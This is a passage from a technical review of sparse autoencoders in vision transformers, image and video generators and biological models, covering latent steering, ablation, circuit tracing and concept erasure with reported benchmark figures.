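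The penalty on discarded latents raised the average monosemanticity score in every setting, with almost no effect on reconstruction. In the supervised model, with k at 32, the score on ImageNet rose from 0.346 to 0.474. The score used the same encoder that the autoencoder was decomposing, so it could have favoured latents that group images the way that encoder does. Class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to the most common class among them, is a useful second check because it relies on human labels, and it rose from 24.4 to 38.4 per cent in the same model.

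The ratio penalty improved these measures less but concentrated more information in the strongest latents. For CLIP with k at 64, classifiers using 1 to 32 of each image's strongest latents averaged 72.5 per cent accuracy, up from 60.1 per cent.

### How features move during training

Järve and colleagues trained a small supervised vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and used autoencoders to follow its features. They trained separate autoencoders, each with 960 latents, for different layers and epochs. To find the same feature elsewhere, they looked for similar rankings of the images by activation. They did this in two ways, by applying the original autoencoder to the other layer's vectors and by searching that layer's own autoencoder for the best-matching latent, and kept the higher correlation.

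A feature "migrates" if the layer where it is easiest to detect shifts by more than one layer. Most migration happened early in training and was towards earlier layers. For some starting points, the average shift was as much as 2.5 layers. No more than 4 per cent of the features from any one starting point moved towards deeper layers. Features in deeper layers settled sooner than those in earlier layers.

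Latents also became more specific. At epoch 1, 70 of the 825 active latents compared responded mainly to a single class. By epoch 300, 461 of 1,406 did.

The network may first learn a feature late in its processing and then find a way to compute it sooner, but the evidence is indirect. It depends on matching latents between autoencoders, and an autoencoder may miss a feature the network has. Choosing the best of 960 candidates will also produce some matches by chance. The results come from a single small architecture, and Järve and colleagues say that repeated runs with different random seeds are still needed.

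### A dictionary for parts of images

CFM ("concept foundation model") is an attempt to build a patch-level dictionary good enough to replace CLIP's own vectors. CLIP's patch tokens are noisy, so Wittenmayer and colleagues first average those that another model, DINO, represents similarly. They then train a Matryoshka autoencoder on about 2 billion patches.

They measure how widely a latent's activity spreads across labelled regions of an image, such as a dog's head, its legs and the background:

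H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the latent's activity that falls in each region. The entropy is 0 if all the activity is in one region and about 0.69 if the activity is split equally between two. CFM averaged 0.333 on a dataset of object parts and 0.539 on one of objects and backgrounds, lower than the other dictionaries in the comparison.

Wittenmayer and colleagues' "impurity" score averages the entropy within each image, so it doesn't measure polysemanticity. A latent that covered only the cat in one picture and only the car in another would score a perfect 0. Their consistency score is more relevant because it compares a latent with the same label across images and gives no credit when only the latent or the label is present. CFM also led on this measure, but its scores were just 15.3 and 13.1 out of 100.

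In a user study of about 900 latents, people saw the five images that most activated each latent, with the regions involved, and rated more than half of the latents mostly or completely consistent. This is encouraging, but the top five images give little evidence about weaker activations.

CFM also links general latents to specific ones. It makes one latent the parent of another if the first is nearly always active on the patches where the second is active. For example, a latent for turtles might be the parent of one for turtle shells. An AI judge examined 1,000 of these links and found a clear direction in 376, of which 300 agreed with CFM. The links also help with naming, because a specific latent in a Matryoshka dictionary often stores only what its parents leave out. CLIP's text encoder matched one such latent to "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, but the name changed to "baked potato" after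 Wittenmayer and colleagues added the parent directions.

Replacing CLIP's vectors with these latents lowered a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.2 to 78.9 per cent, and the average score for dividing images into labelled regions from 41.4 to 41.3. The dictionary therefore keeps most of what CLIP represents about both whole images and their parts.

### Which results depend on captions?

Pach and colleagues repeated their main comparison on the last layers of four encoders, one of which, WebSSL, was trained without text. The table gives the monosemanticity score of the best latent. The best original entry scored 0.01 in all four encoders.

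| Expansion factor | CLIP | SigLIP | AIMv2 | WebSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

WebSSL's latents did about as well as CLIP's, so highly monosemantic latents don't require training on captions. Penalising discarded latents also helps with CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a supervised model. For DINOv2, however, Bağcı and colleagues found that splitting neurons directly gave more interpretable units than any of the autoencoders they compared.

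The best number of active latents seems to depend on the encoder. When *Beyond the Hard Budget* raised k from 32 to 128 without a penalty, class purity fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent in SigLIP 2, but from 24.4 to 6.5 per cent in the supervised model. A setting that works for one encoder may therefore give much more mixed latents in another. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 5 active visual features per image across CLIP's layers, compared with about 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2, which both learn without captions. CLIP may have fewer because captions usually mention only a few things in a picture, but the three models differ in other ways too.

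Automatic naming depends most directly on captions. CFM can name a latent because CLIP places images and words in one space, and a model trained only on images would need another way to connect its latents to words. Lim and colleagues' explanation of adaptation is also specific to models like CLIP, since it concerns how visual features connect to class names. The migration of features, however, has so far been shown only in a supervised model, and training on captions could produce a different pattern.

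## Does changing a feature change what a vision model does?

A latent can match a concept well even if the network never uses that latent. To check whether it does, researchers change the latent while the network runs and see how the output changes. In vision transformers, the output often changes in the way the latent's apparent meaning suggests. But many of the clearest cases are selected examples, and most latents don't push the output towards any particular concept on their own.

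### How to edit a latent

An edit works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activation vector x for each patch.
2. Encode x to get the latents.
3. Decode the latents to get the reconstruction x̂, and save the error e = x − x̂.
4. Set one latent to a new value, at every patch or only at some.
5. Decode the changed latents and add e back.
6. Put the result in place of x and run the remaining layers.

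Without the error, the output would change even if nobody touched a latent. In Lim and colleagues' study, for example, replacing CLIP's activations with reconstructions cost more than three percentage points of accuracy. With the error added back, everything cancels except the edit:

x′ = x + (new value − old value) × d

Here d is the latent's dictionary direction. If a latent for blue feathers has a value of 3, ablating it subtracts 3d, and steering it to 10 adds 7d. Ablation does nothing at patches where the latent is already zero.

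### Birds without their markings

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for testing guesses about what latents represent. The user selects image patches, such as those covering a blue jay's wing, and the interface shows the latents most active there, along with other images that activate them. The user guesses what a latent represents, changes its value and checks whether the model's prediction changes as expected.

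For the bird tests, they trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on patch tokens from a late layer of CLIP. A simple classifier then used CLIP's class token to distinguish 200 species, with 79.9 per cent accuracy. Lowering one latent changed its predictions in these examples:

| Photograph | Latent lowered | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker, which has no blue plumage |
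| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Canada warbler | Black "necklace" markings | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has no red colouring |

Each new prediction is a similar bird that lacks the feature. However, a similar species may already have been the classifier's second choice, in which case a change in another direction could have produced the same prediction. Changes of the same size in random directions would be a useful control.

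The second set of examples used DINOv2 and a classifier that labels every patch. When Stevens and colleagues lowered a latent for sand across a whole image, the classifier relabeled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while the other labels hardly changed. Some edits were less precise. Lowering a latent for cars also removed the label for a van, and lowering one for beds changed the bedspread's label to "table".

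Only one transformer layer and the classifier came after these edits, so the edits had little chance to affect other patches. This makes the test of side effects fairly easy to pass.

The documentation for the code, OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, describes a more systematic test. For each class, it compares a random direction, a random latent, an automatically selected latent and one that a person selected. It then measures two things:

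- the target change rate, which is the share of patches originally given that class whose label changes
- the other change rate, which is the same share for all other patches.

A good latent for sand should have a high target rate and a low other rate. The documentation gives no results, and Stevens and colleagues describe their demonstrations as qualitative. The test sets each latent to −2 times its highest observed value. A ReLU encoder never produces negative values, so this is a much stronger intervention than removing the feature. It could change a label even if the latent's normal activity had little influence on that label.

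### How many latents can steer CLIP?

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured steering across thousands of latents. Their autoencoders had 49,152 latents for each layer of a small CLIP model. They set one latent to the same high value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A latent's steerability is

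S = Σ (p′ − p)²

where p and p′ are a word's probabilities before and after the edit. The sum runs over all the words, and the result is an average over images. If an edit moves nearly all the probability to n words in equal shares, S is about 1/n. A score of 1 therefore means that a single word takes everything, and a score of 0.1 corresponds to about ten words.

Joseph and colleagues counted a latent as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents they sampled (11 per cent) scored above this threshold. About 100, including one for dragons, moved essentially all the probability to one word.

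The remaining latents had little effect or spread the probability over many words. CLIP may still use them. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may have an effect only in combination with others, or represent things the vocabulary has no word for. The value they used, 150, may also have pushed the activations too far from what CLIP normally produces.

The activation vector's 768 original entries were steerable in about the same proportion as the latents. In a sample of a quarter of each, the entries could strongly promote about 50 words and the latents about 550. The sample had 64 times as many latents as entries, and they could promote 11 times as many words. The latents' advantage therefore seems to come from their number rather than from each one being easier to steer. Testing the same number of random directions, about 12,000, would show how much the autoencoder itself contributes.

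Steerability also differs from monosemanticity. A latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, well above the threshold. A latent for Apache helicopters spread its effect over words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which lowers the score even though the words are related.

### Describing a latent by its effect

Pach and colleagues steered an image encoder to change a language model's answers. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the same kind of edit to find out what a latent means. They give the model a blank white image, add one latent's direction at every position in the image encoder, and ask the language model to describe what is highlighted.

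The usual alternative is to show the model the five images that activate the latent most. Ferrando and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which shows those five images and steers the latent at the same time. They tested the descriptions in three main ways:

- **Overlap:** A segmentation program marks the parts of an image that fit the description. The score compares these parts with the latent's active patches, using the same ratio as Mu and Andreas.
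- **Ranking:** An image generator makes pictures from the description. The score is the chance that one of them activates the latent more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.
- **Activation:** This is the latent's average activation on the generated pictures.

The table gives results for 1,000 latents from the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3. The top images for each latent show only the patches where it was active.

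| Source of the description | Overlap | Ranking | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 |
| Top images | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 |
| Top images with steering | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 |
| Random direction | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 |
| Permuted latent directions | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 |

Steering a blank image produced slightly worse descriptions than using the top images, and the hybrid produced the best. Random directions did no better than chance on the ranking test, so the descriptions depend on the particular latent. Overlap is a weaker measure, because descriptions from random directions scored almost three-quarters as high as those from steering.

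Top images can be misleading when a latent represents something in the background, because many of them may also show an animal in the foreground. Steering can help avoid such errors. For one latent, the top images led to the description "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of intertwined branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in overlap. When a heatmap showed where the latent was active, the top images led to a description of an animal for 125 latents where steering pointed to a background feature. Hiding the inactive patches reduced the number to 23, so most of these errors could be avoided without steering.

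Steering can mislead because a model may describe things that aren't in the image even when no latent is steered. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest Gemma 3 model a blank image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly described a blank space. With steering, though, the largest model gave the best descriptions overall. A description is more trustworthy when steering and top images give similar results. Descriptions from top images scored higher on the ranking and activation tests when steering had produced something similar.

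These descriptions also make it easier to search a dictionary. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent for things associated with Germany, including the Brandenburg Gate and Oktoberfest, but nothing comparable in DINOv2. They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions. But a failed search is weak evidence that a feature is missing. Earlier work had identified depth and perspective features as unique to DINOv2, but Ferrando and colleagues found latents that appear to represent them in Gemma's encoder, which, like CLIP, was trained on captions.

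### Following features from layer to layer

Changing one latent doesn't show how the network computed it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images) and looked for connections between the autoencoders' latents.

They estimate how much an earlier latent u contributes to the score m for a class by way of a later latent d:

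importance = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

Here u₀ is the median value of u across the dataset. Suppose a latent for green is 2 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a latent for Granny Smith apples, and each unit of that latent adds 3 to the class score. The connection's importance is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This is a quick approximation of the effect of resetting the green latent to its median.

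Kim and colleagues start with the most important latents in the last layer, find the latents in the previous layer that contribute most to them, and repeat this back to the first layer. The result is a circuit, a small set of connected latents that should account for the prediction. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained latents for green in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8, and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9.

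They tested each circuit by measuring how much of the class score remained when only that circuit was intact. On this scale, an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 100. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit made from | Supervised model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Random latents | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
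| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |

This is good evidence that the models use the information in the selected latents. The "neurons" are again entries of the residual stream, so the comparison provides little evidence about neurons inside the MLPs. The score also depends heavily on how importance is estimated. Without a correction for noisy gradients, latents in the supervised model scored 74.2 instead of 94.1.

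A circuit could preserve the class score even if its internal connections were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore removed latents in one layer and measured how much the activations of the circuit's latents in later layers fell. They fell by about 54 per cent, compared with 31 to 36 per cent in random circuits. This suggests that the connections are partly right, although the drop in random circuits was more than half as large.

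One circuit resembled the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Latents for colour contrast fed into a latent for lines, which fed into latents for curves. Convolutional networks and vision transformers may therefore build some features in similar ways.

Kim and colleagues average each latent over all the patches, so their circuits don't show how information moves from one part of the image to another. The circuits also omit the attention and MLP steps, so they show that one latent affects another but not how.

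### Removing misleading cues

If a network wrongly relies on a latent, ablating that latent should improve the network's answers. Joseph and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where blond hair affected CLIP's judgement of a person's gender. They ablated the latents that were more active on blond people, and in the best layers this raised accuracy for the group CLIP classified least accurately from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent.

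The gain is small, probably six photographs out of 180, since every percentage reported for this group is a whole number of 180ths. Ablating original entries chosen in the same way gained at most two photographs. In a similar test with birds on misleading backgrounds, the best result was an increase from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, and seven of the 12 layers gave no improvement for the worst group. Allowing other groups to lose up to four percentage points raised the best results to 86.7 per cent for the photographs of people and 36.6 per cent for the birds.

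The method worked better against misleading text. CLIP may classify an object as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the picture. Joseph and colleagues added words to ordinary images, found the latents that became more active, then selected others with similar directions. They ablated 495 latents, about 1 per cent of the dictionary. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text, named after the projects that introduced them. Defense-Prefix is an existing method that adds a learned token before each class name.

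| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Ablating latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Ablating the 495 latents helped about as much as Defense-Prefix on two of the sets and slightly less on the third. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. The result shows that CLIP uses this group of latents when text misleads it, but it doesn't show what each latent does.

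For each of seven classes, Kim and colleagues ablated a single latent for a misleading cue. The supervised model associated freight cars with graffiti, for example, and its circuit for a freight-car picture contained a latent for graffiti alongside latents for containers and wheels. The researchers then tested how well the model distinguished pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917.

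By contrast, when Sharma ablated single latents in an aircraft classifier, the prediction never changed. One likely reason is that an ordinary aircraft photograph contains plenty of other evidence for the right answer. A picture with graffiti but no freight car has much less, so removing one latent can change the prediction.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Adding the reconstruction error back keeps an edit precise, but it also preserves whatever the dictionary missed. If part of the graffiti signal is in the error, ablating the graffiti latent won't remove that part. If an ablation has no effect, then, the network may not use the concept, or the concept may still be present in the error or in other latents. Joseph and colleagues' basic autoencoders had 300 to 700 active latents per patch, so many other latents could still carry it.

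An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be large enough to matter. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and they included each layer's error in their circuits as an extra node. In a circuit for a latent that responds to the left side of objects, one of the important nodes was an error node. Something in that error contributes to the latent, but the circuit doesn't show what it is.

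Strengthening the latents without strengthening the error can even make CLIP more accurate. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does this by amplifying all of an image's active latents in the class token, without using any labels. If g is the extra amplification and b is the decoder's offset, the result is

x′ = (1 + g)(x̂ − b) + b + e

CLIP's final comparison with text does not depend on the length of the vector, so the main effect is to give b and e less weight. In a large CLIP model, this improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, with a separate autoencoder for each. The latents evidently held more of the useful information than the error did. But the method assumes a good reconstruction, and *Beyond Interpretability* uses the unmodified CLIP when the reconstruction is poor.

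## Does the method work inside image generators?

Sparse autoencoders find latents in image generators that can be used to add, change or remove recognisable things in the finished picture. But editing with the difference between two sets of activations often works about as well, and some of the best results in removing a concept depend on much more than the autoencoder.

### From noise to a picture

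A diffusion model trains on images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and runs the same network many times, often 50, removing some of the predicted noise at each step. A text prompt steers this process through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image use information from the words in the prompt.

Many systems run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

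prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

Here w sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Steering by adding a latent's direction to both runs barely changes the difference between them. The usual remedy is to add the direction in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the other.

Running the network repeatedly also produces more activation vectors. A layer with a 16 by 16 grid produces 256 vectors per step, one for each position in the image, or 12,800 over 50 steps. The early vectors come from an image that is nearly all noise. Researchers can train a separate autoencoder for each step, share one across all steps, or treat the sequence of vectors at one position across all steps as a single input.

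Researchers attach the autoencoder at different points depending on the architecture. Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages to a small bottleneck and then enlarges it again. In a U-Net, they usually train the autoencoder on what one cross-attention block adds (its output minus its input). Skip connections carry information straight from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so some of it bypasses any edit made at the bottleneck. Newer generators such as Flux are diffusion transformers, which keep one vector per image patch throughout. In these models, researchers can train the autoencoder on the residual stream after a block, as in a vision transformer.

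### Blocks for layout, detail and style

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, avoided the problem of activations changing between steps by studying SDXL Turbo, a U-Net that can make a picture in one step. They generated images from 1.5 million prompts and trained autoencoders on the four of its 11 cross-attention blocks that affected the picture most. Each block supplied 384 million vectors, and the main autoencoders had 5,120 latents, with 160 active at a time.

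They then added and subtracted latents by hand and looked at the resulting images. A block in the shrinking half seemed to control the overall composition. The first block they studied in the enlarging half added details, and the next one controlled colour, texture and style. Edits at the bottleneck had little effect, and the bottleneck's role remained unclear.

Surkov and colleagues ran a more systematic test using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute little pig and a cute little bunny. They started both images from the same noise, then added the latents most specific to the pig while the model generated the bunny, and subtracted some of the bunny's own. They did this for 296 pairs covering nine kinds of edit and counted how many of the selected latents came from each block. The style block supplied most of the latents for changes of colour, material, background and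 style, and the detail block supplied most of the rest.

The composition block supplied few latents for any kind of edit, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the paired pictures already had similar layouts, since they were generated from the same noise and mostly the same prompt. The evidence for this block's role comes mainly from manual edits.

The autoencoders also worked fairly well, without further training, at reconstructing activations from SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and from the ordinary multi-step SDXL model. After the first few steps, the active latents were mostly the same from one step to the next.

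### When is the composition settled?

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. To name the latents, they used detection and segmentation programs to outline the objects in 40,000 generated images. They gave a latent an object's name if its active area matched the object's outline closely enough.

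They used these names to predict where each noun in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, when the network's best guess at the picture still shows nothing recognisable, the predicted and actual areas overlapped by about 0.26 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

An overlap of 0.26 is modest, and some of it could come from general patterns in the generated images, such as the main object being in the centre. Comparing each prediction with an image made from the same prompt but different noise would show how much of the overlap comes from such patterns.

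The edits provide better evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to make ten kinds of object appear in a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening the relevant latents there and weakening them elsewhere. They also tried to change the look of whole pictures with latents for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes.

| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Visual change from the style edit |
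|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance is 25 per cent in the first column. A style edit counted as a success if it raised CLIP's similarity score for the style at all, so even a meaningless edit might often pass. The last column uses LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look.

The image's layout can still be changed early in generation but is mostly fixed by the middle stage, when style is easiest to change. In one example, an attempt to move a book during the middle stage turned a teacup in the chosen quarter of the image into a book and left the original book where it was.

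The layout edits differed in strength between stages, though, at 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Stronger middle-stage edits might have moved more objects, although edits at 400 already distorted the pictures. The early style edits could also have failed because the researchers chose the wrong latents. Each stage had its own autoencoder, and the researchers matched latents between stages by how similar the names of their associated objects were.

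### Following a feature from step to step

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, avoided this matching by training one autoencoder on the whole sequence of vectors at a place in the image. They sampled six of the 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simple linear prediction from one sampled step explained about two-thirds of the variance at the next, so an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence would spend many latents on content that merely carries over. They therefore kept the first vector and replaced each later one with the part that the prediction missed:

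rᵢ = aᵢ − (W aᵢ₋₁ + b)

Here aᵢ is the normalised activation vector at sampled step i, and W and b are the parameters of the fitted prediction. With this change, 64 per cent of latents acted mainly at one transition between steps, compared with 4 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence. One latent appeared fairly early over a grassy area and persisted. Another grew over the last steps and responded to necklaces on display busts.

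To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. The five latents that changed most indicated the right step in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent, the chance rate, for the raw-sequence version.

The new version reconstructed the original activations less accurately, explaining 47 per cent of the variance instead of 58. Its latents are therefore better for finding when something first appears in the image than for describing everything in it. The study covered one layer of each model, with one training run per design.

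### Removing a concept with SAeUron

The most developed use of these latents is to stop a generator from producing something, such as a particular artist's style. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, worked with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 20 objects in 50 styles, which comes with a benchmark for this task. They trained one autoencoder for objects and one for styles, each on a single block but on all 50 steps. They then gave every latent a score at each step:

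score = share of activity with the concept − share of activity without it

A latent's share is its average activation divided by the total for all latents, so a latent active on everything gets a low score. SAeUron selects the highest-scoring latents, fewer than two per object on average. When a selected latent is unusually active, SAeUron multiplies its activation by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept.

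The table compares SAeUron with five of the nine competing methods. "Removed" is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer detected the unwanted concept. "Overall" averages this with two measures of how well the model still produced everything else. FID measures how much generated pictures differ from a reference set, so lower is better.

| Method | Style removed | Style overall | Object removed | Object overall | FID |
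|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 97.9 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 61.4 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.6 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 68.8 | 94.3 | 56.1 | 182.0 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 79.2 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 59.8 |
| CA | 60.8 | 83.2 | 46.7 | 72.9 | 54.2 |

SAeUron was the best method for styles and a distant second to SalUn for objects. ESD and UCE removed more objects but damaged the rest of the model's abilities. SAeUron ranked fourth of the ten methods for image quality, measured by FID.

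Cywiński and Deja trained the autoencoders on every object and style in the test and tuned the settings separately for each object. SAeUron was less accurate on concepts missing from the training data, as one would expect if the dictionary had no suitable latent.

A concept may also be spread over more latents than the method selects. Cywiński and Deja found that even a few random latents could identify objects well above chance. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) used labels during training to tie each concept to a single latent, and reported a 9.22 per cent improvement in object removal on the same benchmark. But someone has to list the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder no longer discovers them by itself.

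### Video generators

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended concept removal to two video generators, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. Its autoencoder has one set of latents for the background and another for unwanted concepts, with a reserved group for each concept. Training uses the generator's attention maps to show where the concept is. At each step of generation, the concept latents mark the affected region, and a second prompt steers only that region towards something harmless.

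EraseSAE lowered the detection rate for nudity from 28.3 to 2.6 per cent in CogVideoX and from 68.1 to 7.1 per cent in HunyuanVideo. The strongest competing method, T2VUnlearning, reached 2.9 and 10.9 per cent. EraseSAE also kept the videos closer to the originals, particularly in CogVideoX, where it scored 75.0 out of 100 for structural similarity, compared with 42.4 for T2VUnlearning. On Flux, which makes still images, EraseSAE reduced the number of explicit details detected from 605 to 160, slightly better than UCE's 173.

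A further comparison on HunyuanVideo shows how much the latents themselves contribute to the removal:

| What happens during generation | Detection rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.1% | – |
| Subtract the concept latents | 51.3% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations in the marked region to zero | 6.6% | 53.5 |
| Steer the marked region with a second prompt | 7.1% | 65.7 |

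Subtracting the latents, the method closest to an ordinary sparse autoencoder edit, left most of the unwanted content in place. The latents were much more useful for finding the concept than for removing it.

Wang and colleagues also measured how exclusively the latents for five celebrities responded to the right person. The average score was 0.76, compared with 0.37 for a standard autoencoder. But the training penalised these latents for responding to anyone else, so the result is weak evidence that the generator itself represents the five people separately.

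### What an edited picture can show

When an edit changes a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, the new label doesn't show whether the edit removed only the blue or changed much else too. With an image generator, the changes are visible in the picture, including any side effects. Surkov and colleagues noticed, for instance, that attempts to delete an object often moved it to another spot. A score for whether the object was present would record the failure but not show that the object had moved.

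A successful edit doesn't show that a latent is monosemantic. Adding a latent's direction could reliably produce roses even if the latent also responds to red dresses.

### Removed concepts can return

A generator that no longer draws a concept for ordinary prompts may still draw it for an unusual one. Cywiński and Deja tested for this with an attack that searches for a five-token prefix to bring the concept back. Their method, SAeUron, lost little accuracy under the attack, while the rival methods lost a lot.

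*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also found SAeUron more robust than ESD and UCE. The most robust method in its tests was ConceptPrune, which sets neurons associated with the concept to zero. The paper's own autoencoder method came second, and the paper reports that it did less damage to unrelated concepts than ConceptPrune. Polysemantic neurons could explain ConceptPrune's greater damage, but so could an imprecise choice of neurons.

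Sparse autoencoders can also help check other removal methods. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) trains them on the original generator and uses the same latents to compare the generator's activity before and after its weights are edited. It then tests whether directions taken from the original model bring the concept back more than matched control directions do.

This robustness does not protect a model whose weights are public. SAeUron acts only during generation and does not change the generator's weights, so anyone with the model could run it without the autoencoder.

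### Spill-over and simpler methods

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single latents with a plain activation difference in diffusion transformers. They trained 150 autoencoders on two fast generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and reused the SANA-Sprint autoencoders on SANA, its slower parent model. A user describes a change in words, such as "red dress", and the system picks the latent whose most activating image patches best match the description. Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" helped, because otherwise the system could pick a latent for dresses.

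The comparison method generates a second picture from the desired prompt and subtracts the original picture's activations from the new ones. Both methods edited only the target region, in 1,000 test cases. "Gain" is how much better the region matched the description after the edit, as scored by an image-text model, and "spill-over" is the visual change outside the region. Both measures are in thousandths, and the latent figures come from the autoencoder with the highest gain.

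| Generator | Latent: gain | Latent: spill-over | Difference: gain | Difference: spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 | 166 | 38.8 | 147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 | 54 | 29.0 | 60 |
| SANA | 30.0 | 242 | 34.8 | 219 |

One latent achieved 78 to 86 per cent of the gain, which is impressive for a direction chosen without using the desired picture. But the activation difference worked better in all three generators and had smaller unintended effects in two. The latents' gain may also be overstated, because the same image-text model selected the latent and scored the result. The main comparison included no random latents.

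An autoencoder that reconstructs well may still offer few latents to choose from. One explained 99.97 per cent of the variance while using only 1.5 per cent of its latents.

Surkov and colleagues had found a somewhat better result for latents in SDXL Turbo. For a given amount of visual change, transferring latents moved the picture closer to the desired prompt than transferring activation differences or neurons, in every kind of edit except deleting objects. They still called the activation difference highly effective, and the latents' results approached those of the activation difference as they transferred more latents.

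The comparison used all 51,200 MLP neurons in each block, ten times the number of latents, so the latents' advantage did not come from having more directions to choose from. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) also found latents in Flux more interpretable than MLP neurons. However, a simpler method that uses actual activation vectors as its dictionary was about as interpretable as the autoencoders.

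These comparisons suggest that neurons in generators mix signals, but they don't show how many are polysemantic. A neuron can also score badly because it responds to something vague or contributes only a small part of one feature. Wang and colleagues assume that removing neurons causes damage because the neurons are polysemantic. A hand count like the one Goh and colleagues made for CLIP would test that assumption directly.

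## Does it work in models of proteins, genomes and cells?

In protein and genome models, sparse autoencoders find latents that match known biology, and researchers can check the matches against large databases of labelled sequences. Results from single-cell models are weaker. Researchers have little direct evidence of polysemantic neurons in any of these models, because the main comparison with neurons only counts how many match a label.

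### What the models read

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, the model used in most of the protein studies, was trained to predict hidden amino acids. It is a transformer, so it differs from an ordinary language model mainly in its data.

Evo 2 reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life and can take in up to a million at once. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, combines attention with three kinds of convolution but still produces one activation vector per letter, so the autoencoder needs no redesign.

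Single-cell models take as input how active each gene is in one cell, with one token per gene. Geneformer and scGPT are both transformers, but Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity values.

### Matching latents to protein labels

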